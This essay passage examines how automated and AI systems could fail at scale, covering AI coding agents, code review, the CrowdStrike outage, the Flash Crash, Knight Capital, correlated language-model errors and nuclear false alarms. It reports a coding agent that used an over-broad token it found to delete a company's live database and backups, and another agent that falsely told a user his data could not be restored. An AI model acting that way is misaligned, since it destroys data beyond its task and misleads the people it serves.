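A 2026 case at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, is better documented because both sides described it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, and the service was down for 30 hours.

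Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains how this happened from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the database. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens with narrower access. Customers who delete data through Railway's website have 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

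In July 2025, an agent at the software company Replit had similarly deleted a user's live data. It told him that he could not restore the data, but he then did so by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. Bad advice of that kind could slow recovery from a larger accident. Still, the harm at PocketOS and Replit was limited to one customer, and in both cases people got the data back.

### How much code AI writes

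Google says AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, and Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and both figures are self-reported. The figures also don't measure how closely people directed the work, since code may count as AI-written even if an engineer specified every function and checked every line.

The Amazon and PocketOS cases involved an agent's actions and its advice. But a fault like CrowdStrike's would have to be in the code itself, so it matters whether anyone reads the code AI writes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program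 that colleagues can review before somebody merges them) from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. AI caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied a typical user's output by 1.46.

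Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

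If the share of changes with no human review has risen from 11 to 32 per cent, and there are 3.1 times as many changes, then about nine times as many now go through without human review. The changes have also become larger.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and outages. They would have missed CrowdStrike's mismatch during the five months when it caused no failures.

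Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. But the gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each change, is given equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell below 30 per cent. Their share was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the difference.

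*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review, and that 67.5 per cent came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these outsiders' changes faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. One would expect the opposite, because outsiders are less likely to know what else a change might break.

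### More code is not always more software

Developers may misjudge how AI affects their speed. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

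That result is now old. METR began a second experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial seemed to take 18 per cent less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR didn't trust the estimate and thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks they least wanted to do without it. This reluctance may be an early sign of overdependence, though people also dislike giving up a tool that merely makes work more pleasant.

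Even when AI makes coding faster, much of the extra code may never reach users, and unreleased code can't crash a hospital's computer systems. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The gap suggests that something between writing and release, perhaps testing or the need to agree on what to build, still limits how fast AI-written code spreads.

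The increase is also concentrated in newer software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the 12 per cent rise could be due to chance. Many of the programs behind banks, airlines and power companies are decades old. AI may therefore be changing the most important software more slowly than the figures from Google and Anthropic suggest, at least until agents get better at working with old code.

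### How a faulty change could spread

When a person writes a change and a colleague reads it, at least two people have some idea of how it works. If an agent writes it, another AI tool reviews it and an engineer approves it without comment, perhaps nobody does. The code can still run well for a year. When it fails, the engineers have to work out what it does while customers wait, so the correction lag grows. Research that He and colleagues cite suggests that AI-written code weakens developers' understanding of their own software. But they also cite an experiment in which programmers found code that others had written with AI no harder to modify than code written without it.

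An AI reviewer may also repeat the writer's mistake. CrowdStrike's validator, which used no AI, failed in this way. It contained the same wrong number as the definition it was checking, so it could not catch the error. An AI reviewer will still catch many slips that a tired colleague would miss. It is least useful when the fault comes from incomplete documents that both it and the writer relied on.

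The fault then has to reach many organisations. Most faults don't, because most code runs in one company's own systems. But nearly all modern programs use shared components, many of them free and some maintained by a few volunteers. In December 2021, security researchers revealed that Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing, had contained a serious flaw since 2013. Thousands of companies had to search their systems for Log4j, and many hadn't known they used it because it was included in other components.

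AI could add to this danger in two ways. Agents could submit more changes to shared components than maintainers can read, and the review figures for open-source projects suggest that some already merge changes with little scrutiny. Coding tools could also write the same flaw separately into thousands of private programs. This would be harder to repair than a flaw in a shared component, because there would be no single file to correct and no list of where the flaw occurs.

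Sharing also has a benefit that private code lacks. When somebody fixes a shared component, everybody who uses it can install the fix.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

Software companies have long had to limit the damage from bad code written by people. One method is a staged release, in which a company first sends an update to a small group of machines and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, it would have brought down about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, the company introduced staged releases for this type of update and let customers choose when to receive them. It also added the missing check on the length of the list and began testing each field with non-wildcard values.

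These measures work equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. Crashes are also considerably easier to notice and reverse than the mistakes in the government and medical cases, which looked much like ordinary decisions. A crashed computer is obvious within seconds, and engineers can restore the old version without first understanding what went wrong.

Staged release works less well against faults that take time to appear. CrowdStrike's mismatch entered the program in February, but a careful staged release of that version would have missed it because no file yet used the 21st field. Only a staged release of the July file would have caught it. A fault triggered by a particular date, or by an unusual load on a power grid, could pass every stage and then appear everywhere at once. By then, older versions might contain it too.

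Rollback requires a backup that survives the mistake. At PocketOS, the agent's command removed the ordinary backups from view along with the database. Railway also kept disaster copies elsewhere, out of the customer's reach. A backup gives little protection from an agent that can delete it, so a useful precaution is to keep a copy where the agent has no access. Giving the agent narrower access would have prevented the accident altogether.

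AI can also find faults that people miss. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent discovered a memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into most smartphones, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Attackers can use the same tools to find flaws before anyone has repaired them. But better bug-finding reduces the risk of accidents, and it may do more to make software safe than careless use of AI does to make it dangerous. The rate of undone changes in He and colleagues' study stayed flat, which is consistent with the two effects roughly balancing.

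### What would have to differ from CrowdStrike

There is no agreed death toll for the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose, for illustration, that it led to 100 deaths. A failure that killed a million people would have to be 10,000 times as deadly. Crashing every Windows computer in the world would affect a little over 100 times as many machines. The outage would also have to last about 500 days instead of five to get the remaining factor of 100 from duration alone.

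The harm would not rise in proportion to the number of machines that crash or the length of the outage. The machines that crashed in 2024 already included many in hospitals and airlines, so adding the world's home computers would not make the outage 100 times as deadly. A longer outage, however, could do far more harm than a proportional estimate implies. A hospital can work on paper for a few days, but if a large region went without power for weeks, people would run out of clean water, food and medicine, and deaths could climb steeply.

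So the number of computers matters less than which services they run and how long those services are down. The second column below is a judgement about what a civilisation-scale version would need, not a forecast.

| | July 2024 | A civilisation-scale version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems hit | 8.5 million Windows computers | Those controlling power, water, fuel or medical supply in many countries |
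| Alternatives | Linux, macOS and over 99% of Windows machines still worked | Most substitutes share the fault or depend on something that does |
| Kind of damage | Computers crashed but were repairable | Equipment damaged, or data lost together with backups |
| Time to withdraw the fault | 78 minutes | Weeks, or no clean version to return to |
| Time to recover | Most machines within five days | Months |
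| Fallback | People could repair machines by hand and work without them for a while | Too few people able to do either |

An accident would need several rows at the same time, though probably not all of them. Long-lasting damage to power systems in many countries would be enough even if every office computer kept working, but crashes with quick recovery would not be, however many machines they affected.

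AI-written code makes some of these conditions more likely. Less human review could let more dormant faults into important software, and repairs would be slower if fewer people understood the code. Agents with broad access can delete data and backups in seconds, which an ordinary bug seldom does. If one supplier gave the same agent standing access to the systems of hundreds of utilities, a single bad inference could delete data and backups at all of them, as happened at PocketOS.

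The other conditions have little to do with who writes the code. Power companies use control systems from different suppliers and of different ages, often keep them separate from office networks, and can operate some equipment by hand. An AI fault would have to overcome these safeguards in many countries before anybody restored service. The known incidents are far less severe. The worst AI-related failure described here was an outage of a shopping site, and Amazon disputes how far AI was responsible for it.

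A civilisation-scale software accident therefore looks possible but very unlikely while utilities keep separate systems and staff who can run them by hand. It would become more likely if utilities moved to common suppliers, connected their controls to the same cloud services and laid off those staff. Cheap AI gives them a financial reason to do all three. An attacker could deliberately create several of the conditions for such a disaster by destroying the backups first and choosing when to strike.

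## Automated trading and errors that many firms share

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that no news explained the fall. In August 2012, a single broker, Knight Capital, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had missed one computer when installing new software.

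Neither event involved language models. But finance has longer experience than most industries with machines that act faster than people can check them, so it is a good place to see what happens when they go wrong and what limits the damage.

### The Flash Crash

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. Prices were already volatile that day, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual.

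At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order.

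This rule keeps the seller's share of the market small, but it can make the program sell faster even when there are no new buyers. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast-trading firms then triple the trading volume by passing the same contracts among themselves, the program sells 2,700.

At first, other traders absorbed the contracts. Some bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall from the futures market into the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade by account, found that the firms that make a living by buying from one trader and selling to the next never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the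 day.

At that moment the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Many individual shares went on falling, because small investors had left orders to sell automatically if a price dropped too far, and there were now few buyers. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal, 36 minutes after the program started selling.

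In this account, no program malfunctioned. The selling program followed its rule, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, the fastest firms, did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The damage came from how different firms' programs reacted to one another, so testing each program on its own would probably have found nothing wrong. The firms were already using different software, and this did not prevent the crash.

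### The dispute over causes

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), denied that the large seller was to blame. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the official figures support its claim about selling while prices rose. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. CME Group says the whole order took about twenty minutes, so the program must have sold the other 40,000 in about seven, at roughly twice the earlier rate, yet prices recovered. The size of the order therefore can't explain the crash without an account of why the buyers left and came back.

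In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders about the market. The CFTC, a US regulator, announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that he had admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day and would have to pay more than $38 million. That is weaker than admitting that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order, millisecond by millisecond, and think it "highly unlikely" that he caused it, because his orders were so far from the current price that they should have had almost no effect on the price. Their own simulation supports the regulators' explanation that a large, clumsily executed order reached the market when traders were already nervous.

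Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. At about the time the crash began, reports of trades in a popular fund that tracks the S&P 500 started reaching the market late, and the delay grew. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to label the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they couldn't trust the prices on their screens, and returned when they could tell which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary.

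Nearly six years after the crash, researchers with a record of every order still disagreed about what had started and ended it. One reason is that they could not see the trading programs' code. If language models at many firms set off a similar event, investigators would have the same problem, and even with full access to the models they might struggle to work out why each one sold.

### Knight Capital

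The Knight Capital failure is much better understood, because it began inside one firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces it back nine years. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, but left the code in place. In 2005 engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature.

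In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose. The technician did not copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

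Knight had several chances to stop this. Before trading began that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. At its average pace that morning, the router would have passed the limit in about a second, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

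Knight had also installed the new code in stages over several days, as careful software companies do, but this didn't help because customers' orders that used the switch only began on 1 August. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well. When engineers don't yet know what is wrong, going back to an old version is a good remedy only if that version is safe.

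The market coped, although Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 companies' shares whose prices moved by over 10 per cent. Some investors therefore paid too much and others got a bargain, and much of Knight's loss must have been other firms' gain. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival, Getco. Other brokers could keep serving customers because they didn't use Knight's router.

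### Ten firms and one model

Suppose that ten trading firms each make a serious error on 1 per cent of days. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten err on the same day is 0.01 to the power of ten, or one in 100 billion billion. With 250 trading days a year, three or more firms would err on the same day about once in 35 years. If all ten use the same model and the errors come from a fault in that model, they all err together on 1 per cent of days, which is two or three times a year.

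Real firms would fall between these extremes, since they might share a model but use different data and staff. The next table assumes that some of each firm's errors have a cause common to all ten, and that the rest are independent. It covers 1,000 trading days, about four years.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Days when at least one firm errs | Days when all ten err |
| --- | --- | --- |
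| None | 96 | almost 0 |
| One-tenth | 87 | 1 |
| Half | 54 | 5 |
| All | 10 | 10 |

The ten firms make 100 errors between them in every row. Without a common cause, they would almost never all fail together, but if just a tenth of the errors share a cause, a joint failure can be expected every four years. Making their systems somewhat different therefore does little to prevent joint failures. The firms would have to remove nearly everything that could make them all err at once.

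Incidents also become rarer when trading firms share a model, as they do when a thousand hospitals share software. Months can pass without one, and a regulator who counts incidents would conclude that the market had become safer.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Ten firms that buy ten different language models could still make the same errors if the models do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models err differently. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford project that compares models, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs.

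Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The pairs tested agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance.

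Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture. But buying from another supplier removes only part of the overlap. For models on Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 54 per cent of the time if they share a company and an architecture, and about 40 per cent if they share neither. Differing in both therefore removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

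On Helm, how often two models agreed depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. Since important institutions will mostly want the best models available, they may choose the ones whose mistakes are most alike. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

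Some of this overlap has ordinary causes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so it isn't surprising that models agree more often than they would by choosing at random. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also agree on the true answer, and the test will count it as a shared error. The 60 per cent is how often the models made the same mistake when both were wrong. It doesn't measure how often both were wrong, so it can't go straight into the ten-firm table. But it does rule out treating different models as independent and using the table's first row.

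Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from the set, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. Not every rejection is an error, since a good recruiter would turn down some of these people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge can't rely on the next firm to judge them correctly, even if that firm uses a different supplier.

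The overlap also weakens the common safeguard of checking one model with another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A bank that checks its trading model with a second model should therefore test the pair on cases where people know the right answer.

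### Herding

Regulators have worried about both shared models and copying. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", and so make markets more volatile. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) adds that he saw a danger in the speed and automatic operation that make AI attractive in the first place. (Financial regulators also expect large gains in productivity from it.)

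Herding means following other traders and ignoring one's own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve system, tested language models in the kind of trading experiment that economists use to study herding in people. The models herded less than people do. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer of the price bubbles that start when investors copy one another.

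The result depended on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models towards making the most profit, the models could be led to herd in cases where herding is profitable, as it sometimes is. Suppose a trader has a hint to sell, and such hints are right 70 per cent of the time. She knows that two other traders have just received equally good, independent hints to buy. One of those hints cancels hers, and the other leaves a 70 per cent chance that buying is right, so she should buy too if the price hasn't moved yet. Real trading firms will certainly tell their agents to make money, so this version of the experiment may be closer to practice than the one with the reassuring result.

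The models also showed some human biases, a possibility Hansen and Lee had allowed for. According to Haoyang Liu's discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they said AI could reduce herding, because a program may be less biased than a person, or increase it, because a program may also reflect human bias.

These experiments don't contradict Kim and colleagues. A herding experiment gives each trader a separate hint and tests whether she trusts it. In a real market, agents might all use the same model to read the same company report and reach the same wrong conclusion. They would then all sell together, even though each relied on its own judgement, as Hansen and Lee's models did. Less herding suggests that one cause of crashes is less likely, but it provides little evidence about crashes caused by shared errors.

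How much this matters depends on how much authority firms give to AI. When Hansen and Lee presented their work at a conference on systemic risk in June 2026, they described a range of possible futures, from people making decisions with AI's help to fully autonomous systems. A human trader who gets the same bad advice as her rivals may still hesitate or be away from her desk, and such delays spread the selling over time.

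### Why a market can stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The one that paused E-mini trading for five seconds in 2010 acts when automatic sell orders are about to set one another off and push the price outside a set range, then 6 index points (about half a per cent) either way. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades happen. The exchange then sets an opening price by auction, as it does every morning. Five seconds is too short for most people to decide anything, but the pause stops the fall from triggering more selling and gives buyers' programs a chance to return.

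A circuit breaker in one market doesn't protect the others. Accenture fell to one cent nearly four minutes after the E-mini had paused. Shares could trade for a penny because dealers who had to post a price at all times could post an absurd one that they never expected anyone to accept. CME Group urged regulators to ban such quotes and adopt uniform rules across markets. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, the SEC and the exchanges began a six-month trial that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes.

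Exchanges also cancelled nearly 21,000 of the day's share trades as erroneous. They could do this because a trade is an entry in a record, and both sides can usually return what they received. But CME Group told regulators that it had not cancelled or repriced any futures trades, so the mutual fund company's sale stood.

Circuit breakers that react to prices would not have caught most of Knight's errors, because its router could lose money on a share without moving the price much. Knight needed its own limit to block orders before they reached the market, and an SEC rule already required one.

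Prices also recover because somebody profits from correcting them. Anyone who noticed Accenture shares at one cent had a strong reason to buy them. But people usually don't see a false welfare debt or a missed tumour in someone else's file, and they gain nothing by acting if they do.

Some financial errors lack this protection too. Suppose ten banks judge borrowers with similar models that all underrate the same risk. No price drops suddenly, so no circuit breaker trips, and the banks go on making bad loans for years. By the time borrowers default, they have spent the money, so nobody can cancel the loans as exchanges cancelled those trades. Any civilisation-scale harm from AI in finance is more likely to come from a slow error like this, which could weaken banks in many countries at once, than from a half-hour crash. But to reach that scale, a banking crisis would have to do lasting damage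 to those countries' institutions or cause deaths on a huge scale through poverty, and governments would have many chances to intervene first.

Most of the other functions in which people might overrely on AI have no circuit breaker. Software companies come closest, since they can halt a release and restore an old version. Australia could have had one for Robodebt, such as a rule that suspended all new debts once the tribunal had overturned, say, 20 for the same reason. The rule would have cost the government little, and a suspension would have harmed hardly anyone. But nobody had written one, and the officials who could have stopped the scheme without it didn't want to.

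Stopping an automated system is itself dangerous in medicine. An exchange can close for five minutes and do its customers no more harm than if it had opened late, but when a hospital turns off its sepsis software, staff must be able to treat patients without it. A hospital may also not know when to turn the software off, because no single number changes within seconds when its diagnoses go wrong.

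## Nuclear warning and military targeting

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, whereas stock exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades of May 2010. If one country's leaders believed a false warning and launched missiles in response, that mistake could start a nuclear war, as in Slopworld, and kill millions of people within an hour.

American and Soviet warning systems produced several serious false alarms between 1979 and 1983. None involved AI, but declassified American records describe in detail what went wrong and how the people on duty found out.

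### How the American system worked

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars that then track the missile. Because the two methods rely on different physics, a single fault or natural event is unlikely to cause false readings in both.

NORAD, the North American air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup for that centre, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars.

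If something looked like an attack, officers held a conference call at one of three levels. A missile display conference connected the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had convened one.

At the lowest level, duty officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980, or about two a week. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat.

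*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. The first, on 3 October 1979, began when a rocket body falling out of orbit registered on radar as a missile fired from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom noted that the duty officer should also have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but that the officers had only considered it. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

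### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live warning displays showed a test scenario as a real Soviet attack, with over 200 submarine missiles on their way. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false, presumably because the scenario's designers had wanted it to look real. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

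Officers determined that the warning was false by checking the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no launches. Staff at SAC and the Pentagon, who had their own links to the sensors, noticed within a minute that the sensor data did not match the warning. Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to reach its own assessment.

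By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown's version is probably right, because he was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, although he also had a reason to reassure the president.

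Brown assured Carter that this couldn't happen again, because staff could no longer connect the test computer without warning everyone first. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real data twice more the following March. In one case, software at an unfinished radar site processed a simulated target as real, and in the other, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Staff recognised both errors at once. In the second case, everyone concerned had received 72 hours' notice of the test, so the new precaution stopped people from believing the false data, although it didn't keep the data out. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate $16 million centre.

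### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and then 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. It took this precaution even when it knew the data were doubtful, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy.

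Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first warning. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference automatically led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

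Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see this because their screens received the data by another route. The fault recurred on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it. A program change they had made to catch it didn't work, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

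Afterwards NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and gave its staff a display showing what they were sending out. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warning should be compared with the direct sensor data before the crews were alerted. These were sensible changes, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that the false events had not stopped.

### How close the American alarms came

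Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both may be true, because the two governments could have badly frightened each other without either launching a weapon. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

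The National Security Archive also reports that Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought a false alarm could have turned out worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. If the exercise had taken place eleven weeks later, on the night the chip failed, the sensors would have detected real launches during the false alarm.

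In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former White House official, recounts a story from these years that he heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

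The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the Archive has since published Odom's remark that he had monitored the conference call that night. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski was preparing to advise retaliation based on a number he had been given by telephone, while officers who could see the sensor readings already doubted it.

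### Stanislav Petrov

The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated one missile launch from Montana and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at its command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Later accounts usually attribute it to sunlight reflected from high clouds. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov said he doubted the alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing. His distrust was reasonable, since the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Johnson's Russia List's *Nuclear Near Miss*.

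Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world* (2022) praises Petrov's judgement but disputes the common belief that he prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it before anyone acted. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. If every level had believed the alarm, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces for a later order.

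This is a strong argument against the legend, though it assumes Soviet leaders would have followed their plans in a crisis. The essay concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. It adds that the designers were particularly proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the satellite data, and that the computers were wrong.

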